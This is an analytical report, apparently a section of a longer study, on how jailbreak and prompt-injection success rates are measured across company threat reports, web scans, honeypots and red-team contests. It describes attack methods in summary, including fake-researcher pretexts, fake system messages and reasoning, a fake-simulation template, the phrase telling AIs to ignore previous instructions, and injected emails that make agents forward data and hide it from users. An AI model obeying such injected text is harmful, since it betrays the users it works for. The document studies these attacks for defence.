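The number of techniques also stayed flat, but it was a poor guide to risk, and the way attackers used Claude seemed to change in more important ways. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The campaign differed because its attackers had built software that let Claude carry out many of the steps by itself.

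Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, presents the rise as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. The longer version acknowledges that better detection may explain part of it. A simple calculation shows how much better the detection would have to be to explain all of it. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from 33.5/66.5 to 56.1/43.9, and

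$$\frac{56.1/43.9}{33.5/66.5}\approx 2.5$$

The whole rise could have occurred without any change in the attackers if higher-risk accounts became 2.5 times as likely to be included in the study, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large but not absurd change for one year, because accounts went through several stages of selection. Anthropic had to notice, investigate and ban an account, and the researchers then kept only those with enough detail to analyse.

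The scores could also have risen because Claude became more capable. They include the model's contribution to the harm, so a user who made the same requests as before could receive a higher score with a more capable version. Guru and colleagues cite the shift toward work inside victims' networks as evidence of a real change, and it probably is some evidence. But attackers may ask for this kind of help more often because the model has become better at it, and the filters that affect the risk scores also affect the mix of requests.

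Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, influence campaigns and attempts to develop weapons. According to the report, the largely autonomous methods that a suspected state-sponsored group used in November 2025 had since spread to every class of cyberattacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same work.

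If this is right, the attackers are changing even where the requests are not. Many more people are becoming able to carry out a step that only a few skilled groups could once manage, just as a jailbreak spreads when someone posts it online. The report has no count of failed attempts, so it can't show whether a larger share of their jailbreaks succeeds. It also can't show how well the strongest safeguards work in use, because all the misuse, except one case of copying a model's abilities, involved models other than Claude Fable and Mythos.

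Google's reports contain some rare evidence about attack methods. In November 2025, Google described users who pretended to be security researchers, or students in a hacking contest, to persuade its Gemini model to help them. Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described much the same trick. To find flaws in a router, a hacking group had told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a story about auditing the device. The method evidently remained in use for at least six months, though Google doesn't say how often people used it or how often it worked.

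New kinds of misuse seem to join the old ones rather than replace them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a new phase in which attackers used malware that calls an AI model while the malware is running. Yet in May 2026, the group found that attackers still used AI most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include romance scams and covert influence campaigns, both much older than chatbots.

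The evidence that harmful requests are fairly stable is therefore better than the evidence that attack methods are, but it mostly covers broad categories. Requests for malware, for example, can stay equally common while the malware itself becomes far more dangerous.

### Instructions hidden on the web

Some attackers leave their prompts in public, where anyone can check whether they are still there. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and two databases of internet-connected servers for prompt injections. They found 15,387, most in places that only a machine would normally read, such as the hidden parts of a page. Many tell any AI that reads the page to ignore its previous instructions and output random numbers.

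The wording was highly repetitive. The researchers grouped the injections into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the cases. They also checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

These figures probably make injections seem longer-lived than they are, because the researchers started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and looked backwards. If a website had 100 permanent injections and another 100 that its users replaced every month, half of the injections on any given day would be at least a year old. But over a year the site would have had 1,300 different injections, and only 8% of them would have lasted the whole year.

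The injections looked less stable when followed forwards in time. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in their HTML elements were gone. Some sites may have shown the automated browser a different page, but in other cases the owner had removed a job listing or changed a form. The two results cover different sets of injections, so they aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that a large share lasts for months.

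The method may also partly explain the small number of templates. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases compiled from known attacks and variations on them, so they could find only injections that resembled those. They would usually have missed a completely new template or one in another language. The count also gives a lot of weight to a few large websites. Four of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one host.

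These injections also differ from jailbreaks. About 4,100 of them aim to protect personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to identify bots, so many of the people behind them are website owners who want AI systems to leave their content alone. They often can't see whether an injection works, so they have little reason to change it, whereas someone who tries a jailbreak in a chat window sees at once if it fails and can try another. In tests with 13 models, only 3.9% of injections worked when the model received the page as plain text, and fewer worked in other formats, so a template can evidently last for a year without being effective.

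A honeypot is a fake server that records what its visitors do, including attackers who think nobody is watching. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four servers that looked like unprotected installations of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. The servers ran no model and returned canned answers. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

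Most visitors only asked which models the server had or sent simple sums to see if it worked. Of nearly 56,000 requests for a response, Elzer and colleagues classed only 19 as toxic, including one for a methamphetamine recipe. The canned answers may have put off anyone with more serious plans, so this is weak evidence that such requests are rare on real servers. The visitors also tried about 500 times to download models that had been modified not to refuse. A person with such a model no longer needs a jailbreak, so some of the most determined users may leave the attack population.

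A single address made 63,690 of the interactions, or 22% of the total. Similarly, Google reports that a North Korean group sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts about software flaws. One attacker this active can skew any success rate measured per attempt. If one attacker makes 22% of all attempts and succeeds half the time, while everyone else succeeds 1% of the time, the overall rate is about 12%. When that attacker leaves, it drops to 1%. A population of attempts can therefore be unstable even if nearly all the attackers stay the same.

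### Whom the records leave out

A company can log every message it receives and still not recognise most of the attacks. Let $q_m$ be the true share of attacks that use method $m$, and $c_m$ the chance that the company detects such an attack. The method's share of the detected attacks is then

$$\frac{q_m\,c_m}{\sum_j q_j\,c_j}$$

A detector can catch some jailbreak methods far more often than others. Piet and colleagues' regularly retrained detector caught over 99% of the mostly human-written jailbreaks in their dataset, but only 14% of successful prompts with GCG strings, which were not in its training data. If attackers used the two kinds equally often, GCG prompts would make up about 12% of the attacks a company recorded using this detector.

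Such a log can show a decline even when nothing has improved. If attackers sent 1,000 human-written jailbreaks a month, the detector would record nearly all of them. If half of the attackers switched to GCG, which the detector rarely catches, it would record about 570. The company might conclude that attacks had fallen by more than 40%, even though there were just as many as before.

Another problem is that banned users can come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned after the company had shut it down. Google found attackers using automated systems to register new accounts and switch between them. Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so one person with three banned accounts could count as three of their 832 actors. If people return with better-hidden accounts, they would also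 appear in the records to have left.

No company sees everything an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If one model refuses a request and the attacker takes it to another, the first company records a failed attempt, while the second may record an ordinary question. Stolen access also makes records misleading. Anthropic's September report describes a group of data thieves who stole a victim's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their activity ran under the victim's account.

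Public collections also have gaps, because some people keep their jailbreaks private. Shen and colleagues found that a cluster of prompts called "Anarchy" took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, because Discord users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly in case companies noticed them. Someone who tracked only Reddit would have dated the method almost five months too late. The researchers saw it earlier because they had joined that Discord server, which they found through a public directory. Methods that people share only with friends, or with nobody, don't appear in the data.

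Case studies are biased toward change. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. If a company published only new kinds of misuse, every report would describe a changing threat, even if 99% of misuse stayed the same from year to year. Such a report can prove that a method exists, but not how common it is. Evidence that an old trick persists is more convincing in these reports because they favor newer ones. So the return of the fake security expert in Google's reports is more informative than a single example would normally be.

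## What do red-team competitions sample?

Company records miss attacks that nobody recognised. A red-team competition largely avoids this problem, because the organiser chooses the targets, records every attempt and provides a judge. But the attacks come only from people who decided to enter, and the rules and prizes affect what they try.

### How a contest produces attacks

The American AI security company Gray Swan runs some of the largest contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. The first was fairly small, with 631 participants and 100,000 attempts, according to Gray Swan.

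Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* describes a much larger contest, held in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a customer database. For each scenario, the organisers chose a harmful request, which they call a target behaviour. In one scenario, participants tried to get another patient's records from an AI medical clerk. In another, they tried to make an AI sales agent charge $350 for vials of insulin that had a legal maximum price of $35. The organisers thus fixed the distribution of requests, $D$, and the participants supplied only the attack methods.

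Code names hid the models' identities, and new scenarios and models appeared every Saturday. An automated judge gave instant verdicts, and government experts handled appeals. Participants had to write every attack by hand and keep it private until 30 days after the contest. The sample therefore contains no attacks found by automated search, and a working jailbreak couldn't spread among participants as it does on a forum.

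The prizes totalled $171,800. Half went to the people with the most successes, but each participant could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour, and speed decided ties. Another $45,000 was to be divided equally among successes. For example, if 3,000 successes shared a $15,000 pool, each would earn $5. The first person to elicit every behaviour in a week's set from the same model would also earn a $300 bonus.

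Under these rules, a participant who succeeds should move on to another target. A fraudster who found a working trick would probably keep using it until it stopped working. The contest data should therefore contain fewer repeats of successful attacks than real misuse does, and more attempts at targets the participant hasn't yet broken.

Other contests reward different things. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest that gave teams extra points for beating a level early or for beating one that most other teams failed. This draws effort toward the hardest targets. An attack in this contest could also fail in more ways. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) explains that participants wrote an email to an AI assistant, which had to retrieve the email, fail to detect the attack and then use a tool with exactly the right arguments.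 Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* announced a small contest at a hacking conference, with four $250 prizes for attacks that impressed the judges and no reward for speed. The same people would presumably produce quite different attacks under each set of rules.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people entered the spring 2025 contest and made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on each of the 44 behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) published attack success rates ranging from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Participants made an average of 68 attempts per success against the Claude model and 15 against the Llama model.

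The contest mixed direct attacks, in which the participant talked to the agent, with indirect prompt injections, which were hidden in something the agent would read. Zou and colleagues report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall, which implies that indirect attacks had about a third of the weight in the overall rate. If they had had two thirds, the overall rate would have been about 20%, with the same models and equally skilled attackers. The organisers' choice of scenarios largely determines this mix.

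The researchers also tried successful attacks on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, and models from the same company often had similar weaknesses. One template had a slot for the harmful request, like the jailbreaks on JailbreakChat. It succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

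### The 2026 competition and attacks on innocent users

The user is the attacker in an ordinary jailbreak but usually the victim in an indirect prompt injection. Suppose a manager at the restaurant chain asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's emails. One email, supposedly from a supplier, tells the assistant to forward the chain's price list to an outside address and not to mention it. The manager may see only an ordinary summary. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) stresses that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see.

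This also changes the attack population. Outside a contest, attackers often get no feedback, as with the injections found on the web. The number of attacks an agent encounters also depends on how much material from strangers it reads, not only on how many attackers there are.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in indirect prompt injection. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Four of the scenarios were in a pilot round and were left out of the main results. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent was supposed to find urgent emails, and the attacker tried to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

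After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants knew much more than most real attackers would. They saw the conversation so far, knew which action they had to trigger, and got immediate feedback. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That claim is too strong because, although the extra information probably raised the success rate, a more skilled group, or the same group with more time, could have raised it further. The contest also left out attacks that build up over several turns.

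### Why a steady success rate can mislead

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which is some evidence of stability. The success rate could have fallen as participants used up the easy targets, or risen as they learned. Either these effects were small or they roughly cancelled out, perhaps because the second main round introduced new scenarios.

The lines were only roughly straight. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, successes sped up at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a working method and begun to reuse it. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 had sharper bends, which coincided with the discovery of templates that worked on many models.

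More importantly, the models didn't change in response to the attacks. If a company had trained its model to resist a successful template, or blocked it with a classifier, the line might have flattened. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off any separate filters. The steady rate shows only that a fairly constant group of people, with constant incentives, kept succeeding about as often against fixed models. The rate might change if the people, incentives or models did.

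The group itself can make a big difference. Suppose the restaurant chain holds a contest to steal its four secrets. A hundred amateurs make 90 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, while one expert makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 30% of the time. The pooled success rate is

$$\frac{9{,}000\times 1\%+1{,}000\times 30\%}{10{,}000}=\frac{90+300}{10{,}000}=3.9\%$$

If the expert is absent, the rate is 1%. With or without the expert, successes rise in a straight line as long as everyone works at a steady pace. Someone who saw only the first contest might predict 3.9% for the next one and be wrong by a factor of about four. If the expert joined halfway through, the line would bend upward, even though the chatbot would be as secure as before.

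### How much a few people matter

Real contests depend heavily on a few people. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

It is less clear whether these people were unusually skilled. The 88% figure applies about equally to attempts and successes. If the same 50 people lead on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried far more. However, the 50 most successful people may not be exactly the 50 most active, and committed participants may have spent more time on the hardest targets, which would hide their skill.

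The 2025 contest shows clearer signs of skill. The top ten participants, about 0.5% of entrants, had 8,955 successes in total, about 14% of all successes. The top five each had 924, which was probably the highest possible score. The one-success rule therefore limited how much a single expert could add to the total. Without it, the most skilled people might have had an even larger share of the successes.

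Successful templates can be just as concentrated. In the 2026 data, the researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that had worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave the attacker a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios came from a single participant. If the participant behind the simulation template had skipped the contest, the template might not have appeared in the data, even though the weakness it exploited would still have existed.

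Frequencies of attack methods have the same problem. The researchers used language models to sort the attacks into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts, had the highest success rate, 4.3%. The researchers warn that an attacker who repeatedly uses a favourite strategy can distort such figures, and they found no obviously right way to correct for this.

Confidence intervals don't solve this. For scenarios in which agents use tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow is about what one would expect from 90,000 independent attempts. But attempts by one person are related, and a standard correction for this is

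$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $m$ is the number per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. The 50 most active participants made about 4,800 attempts each, or 239,000 in all. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference between people of about two percentage points, those attempts are worth about 4,900 independent ones. An interval for their success rate should then be about seven times as wide. Even this wider interval would assume that the next contest drew its participants from the same pool.

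### The pool can change from one contest to the next

Some evidence suggests that the pool changes. Kahn (2026) interviewed Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In 2024, participants mostly tried to trick chatbots, and the best of them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contests now involve setting traps for agents, which takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The company's online community still has about 15,000 members, but only because Gray Swan has worked hard to keep them interested.

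The company launched a redesigned platform in October 2026, with beginner challenges and a $300,000 contest. The prize money may attract more experts and the beginner challenges more novices, so the average success rate could rise or fall. A change in the rate from 2024 to 2026 would partly reflect who took part.

Two competitions at DEF CON, the hacking conference, provide a more direct comparison. Creo and colleagues compared samples from 6,399 conversations at the first event and 72,050 at the second, held a year later. The differences between the two events, the largest in the whole study, were medium-sized, with a Cliff's delta of −0.45 for length and 0.39 for compressibility. Leaving ties aside, a random text from the event with longer texts was longer than one from the other event about 72% of the time. Most comparisons between hacking or jailbreak communities and the general public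 gave smaller differences.

Creo and colleagues treat the two events as samples of the same population, and take the result as support for their view that different kinds of users write equally complex prompts. The result also shows that two contests at the same conference can produce very different samples. Differences in tasks, models, rules and participants may all have contributed, and their effects can't be separated with these data. Many of the conversations weren't jailbreak attempts, since participants also asked ordinary questions to see what the model could do. The result is therefore better evidence that two contests shouldn't be treated as interchangeable than that jailbreaks changed.

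Two contests can have similar overall success rates without sampling the same population of attempts. Gray Swan's competitions had pooled success rates of 3.5% in 2025 and 3.2% in 2026, but they used different models and scenarios, and only the second generally required attackers to hide what they had done. Organisers may also choose targets that are hard enough to be interesting but easy enough to keep people playing, which would keep the rate fairly steady even if the models changed.

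Some attack methods did recur. Fake system messages and fake reasoning were among the common successful methods in 2025, and participants used both again in the 2026 competition, with some success. This agrees with the evidence from real use that broad methods can last longer than individual prompts. But both contests ran on the same platform, so some of the same people may have entered both and reused their favourite methods.

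### Attempts, participants or behaviours

The choice of what to count also affects how much one person matters. In the restaurant contest, suppose the amateurs together obtain three of the secrets, but only the expert can get the code to the safe:

| What one counts | Without the expert | With the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 1% | 3.9% |
| Participants with at least one success | 60% | 60% |
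| Secrets that anyone obtains | 75% | 100% |

The share of successful participants hardly changes, because the expert is one person among 101. This share is a reasonable measure of how easily a typical entrant can break the chatbot, but it gives almost no information about the best attackers. It also depends on how many novices sign up, try a few times and leave. A summary in Gray Swan's tracker lists 4,508 participants, of whom 1,179 (26%) had at least one success, though only 2.8% of participants' attempts succeeded.

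Counting by behaviour measures whether any attempt at a behaviour succeeded. In the 2026 contest, someone succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of the scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. By this measure, Gemini looks about three times as vulnerable as Claude, compared with 17 times when counting by attempt. The figure can rise but not fall as people make more attempts, and eventually it can't distinguish between models. In 2025, all 22 models reached 100%.

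Even the number of attempts is hard to pin down. In the 2026 contest, participants looked at the agent's response and decided whether to send it to the judge. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. In the published rates, every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure, although some may have been successes that the participant overlooked or chose not to submit. Duplicates were also removed, so someone who sent the same text to the same model twenty times would count as having made one attempt. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers succeed when they resend the same text.

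### What happens when attacks move to another model

Contest organisers can avoid some of these problems by collecting successful attacks and trying the same set on every model. Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 attacks from the 2026 competition, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B.

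These rates are much higher than in the contest for most models because the researchers had discarded the failed attacks. Attacks from the weaker models also dominated the set, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus. A different selection would have given different rates, so the 53% isn't a forecast of how often new attacks on Qwen will succeed.

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. The researchers suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. That may be right, but part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The Opus attacks all come from scenarios in which somebody broke Opus, and those scenarios are probably easier on other models too. Participants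 could also adapt a trick that worked on one model to the next, which would make the collected attacks look more transferable.

Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model each had originally broken, so a single success in a contest doesn't mean an attack is reliable. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The researchers acknowledge that testing each attack several times would have given more stable results.

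Still, transfer is useful evidence about whether a weakness is specific to one model. If one participant's template works on nine models, the companies behind all nine have something to fix, even if people rarely use the template.

### Rankings and frequencies

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that contests give a better idea than fixed tests of how models will hold up against real adversaries. This is convincing for finding failures, because people can invent attacks that a fixed test doesn't contain, and a successful attack proves that the failure is possible even if the participants were unrepresentative.

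Contests can also rank models well. In the 2026 competition, which hid the models' names, most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the ranking hardly changed as attempts accumulated. Differences in the number of attackers are therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the attack success rates for Opus (0.5%) and Gemini (8.5%). Smaller gaps are less reliable. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because participants had already learned what worked on other models. The ranking can also depend on the type of test. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 contest, but Qwen and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were more vulnerable than Gemini to the collected attacks.

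The rankings also apply only to the versions that people attacked. Most models in the 2026 contest ran with extended reasoning turned off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on. A company that relies on a strong external filter might rank higher with the filter in place.

Contests can't show how often attacks will succeed in deployment, and Dziemian and colleagues say that the absolute rates should not be read that way. Dziemian is less careful in a shorter account, arguing that a 0.5% success rate is a serious concern because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs every day. The 0.5% is a share of attacks, and most emails and webpages aren't attacks. An agent that reads 5,000 inputs a day would suffer 25 successful attacks a day only if every input were an attack. If one input in 10,000 contains an injection as effective as those in the contest, the agent will suffer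 a successful attack about once every 400 days. An agent that criminals have chosen as a target could suffer far more. A contest can't be used to estimate what share of a deployed agent's inputs are attacks, because its participants are there to attack.

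## What happens to a measured success rate when attackers respond to the defence?

The models in Gray Swan's contests stayed the same while people attacked them, but developers patch real products against attacks that work, which gives attackers a reason to try something else. The success rate a developer measures when testing a patch before release can therefore be too low, even if the test used a perfectly representative sample of last month's attacks.

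### A patch that tests better than it works

Suppose 90% of the attempts on a chatbot use role-play, which succeeds 10% of the time. The other 10% use a forged authorisation, which succeeds 4% of the time. The overall success rate is

$$0.9\times 10\%+0.1\times 4\%=9.4\%$$

The developer then writes a patch that cuts the success rate of role-play to 1% but has no effect on forged authorisations. On the old mix of attacks, the patched chatbot's rate is

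$$0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 4\%=1.3\%$$

and the developer can truthfully report that the patch stops 86% of the attacks that used to succeed.

Once the patch is live, people who relied on role-play find that it hardly ever works. If half of them switch to forged authorisations, the success rate rises to 2.65%. If all of them switch, it settles at 4%. The patch is still worth having, because 4% is less than half the original rate, but a third of the improvement measured in the test is lost.

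The developer could have predicted the 4% from the same test by looking at each method separately, since 4% is the success rate of the best remaining method. That only works if the test includes the method that attackers switch to. If the patch leads someone to find a third method that succeeds 12% of the time, the rate could end up higher than before the patch. The third method would have worked all along, but nobody had much reason to look for it while role-play was easy.

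### The defender moves first

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, default becomes more likely. The paper's main step is to replace the usual fixed data distribution with one that depends on the deployed model.

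For jailbreaks, let $Q(d)$ be the distribution of attacks that people use once defence $d$ is in place. The success rate of attacks shaped by one defence, $d$, against another defence, $d'$, is

$$R(d,d')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q(d)}\,[\,p_{d'}(x,a)\,]$$

Before a release, the developer can measure $R(\text{old},\text{new})$, which is 1.3% in the example. After attackers respond, the rate is $R(\text{new},\text{new})$, or 4%. Perdomo and colleagues call the first kind of quantity "decoupled performative risk" and the second "performative risk".

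The difference can also lead a developer to choose the wrong patch. Suppose a second patch would cut the success rates of both methods to 3%. It looks worse than the first patch on the old attacks (3% against 1.3%), but is better once attackers switch to whichever method works best (3% against 4%).

Economists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a move, and the followers see it and choose their best reply. The leader should therefore pick the move that gives the best result once the followers have replied, which here is the second patch.

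Researchers used such games to study spam filters before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots. In the standard model, someone who would ideally send message $x$ sends the version $x'$ that maximises

$$u(x',d)-c(x',x)$$

where $u$ is the benefit of sending $x'$ when the filter is $d$, and $c$ is the cost of changing the message. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) points out that spammers have to balance getting past the filter against the original purpose of the email. Jailbreakers have a similar problem, because a heavily disguised request may get a useless answer. In the patch example, a role-player will switch only if an extra three percentage points of success are worth the trouble of learning the other method.

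*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2019) notes that spammers only want to get their messages through, not to damage the filter for its own sake. An attacker with the same attitude may never look for the best method, or may go to another company's chatbot. The 4% therefore assumes that attackers stay and make a fairly serious effort.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

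Three of the defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add instructions to the prompt. RPO is the defensive string that Zhou and colleagues optimised against the worst case. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on example attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

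The researchers used three automated attacks. The first trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for progress, with 32 sessions of five tries for each target. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, and it beat Data Sentinel. The second attack needs access to the model's internals. The team used it only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. The third used a language model to search for attacks by repeatedly rewriting the most promising ones, with a limit of 800 queries.

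The team ran the search on up to 80 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on this benchmark, and the search raised it to 96%. For the defences that work with any model, the table compares the search with a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
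|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so it couldn't have shown whether any of the defences helped. Successful searches usually needed few queries, with medians between 13 and 110 across the models and defences.

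However, adaptation to the defence explains only part of these results. The success rate also rose for models with no added defence, from 30% to 100% for Gemini and from 0% to 75% for GPT-5 Mini. Much of the rise in the other rows probably also comes from using a stronger attack rather than from adapting to the particular defence.

The results for MELON show more clearly how much attackers gain from knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about MELON and 95% when it was told how MELON worked.

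Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting offer no improvement over an undefended model. This looks right for Gemini, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be luck, because results vary a lot between runs of the search, but the table doesn't show that the defence is useless.

When the search attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which real attackers usually can't see. The researchers allowed plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. Their figures are therefore evidence about the worst case, not forecasts of how often ordinary attackers will succeed.

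### What the human attackers did

The team also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both the contest and the search covered 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defence. Between them, the participants succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

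The 100% success rate is for the attackers as a group, and most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. A developer could report from the same contest either that MELON stops at least 97% of human attacks or that it always fails.

Some attacks succeeded more often with a defence than without it. With the Protect AI filter on, for example, 32.5% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 12.8% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Participants may have reused what they had learned on the undefended version, or a more skilled group may have tried the defended one. The researchers had not told participants that some of the models might have defences, so participants responded only to what they saw.

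### Adapting or just trying again

Researchers often call an attack "adaptive" if the attacker gets several tries, even if the attacker doesn't change anything in response to the defence. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, separated repetition from adaptation. They had a language model attack two small models, with up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. Their strongest defence adds protective instructions to the prompt and then has the model check its own answer.

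On Qwen2.5-7B, this defence allowed a success rate of 9.7% with a fixed set of prompts and 45.0% with ten attempts. To find out why, the researchers repeated the attack on 100 requests while hiding the model's replies. The attacker learned only that each attempt had failed:

| Requests broken out of 100 | No defence | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
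| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from repeated attempts. Attackers who could read the replies broke seven more requests under the defence than those who couldn't, but this could be chance in such a small sample. An attacker who has ten attempts and can't see the replies still adapts somewhat, since a failure is a reason to write something different, but much less than one who studies how a defence works.

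When an attacker makes ten attempts, the judge used by Bayoumi and colleagues has ten chances to report a false success, so its errors can affect comparisons between conditions. The researchers argue that they don't, because the same judge scored every condition.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the same study found a real example of the problem with the two patches. With fixed prompts, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against Spotlighting and 8.0% against a self-reminder, a note telling the model to refuse harmful requests. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 31.3% and 16.3%. A developer who tested only with the fixed prompts would have had no reason to prefer the self-reminder.

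Other comparisons differ in more than whether the attacks adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases, and the adaptive attacks on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Some of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases.

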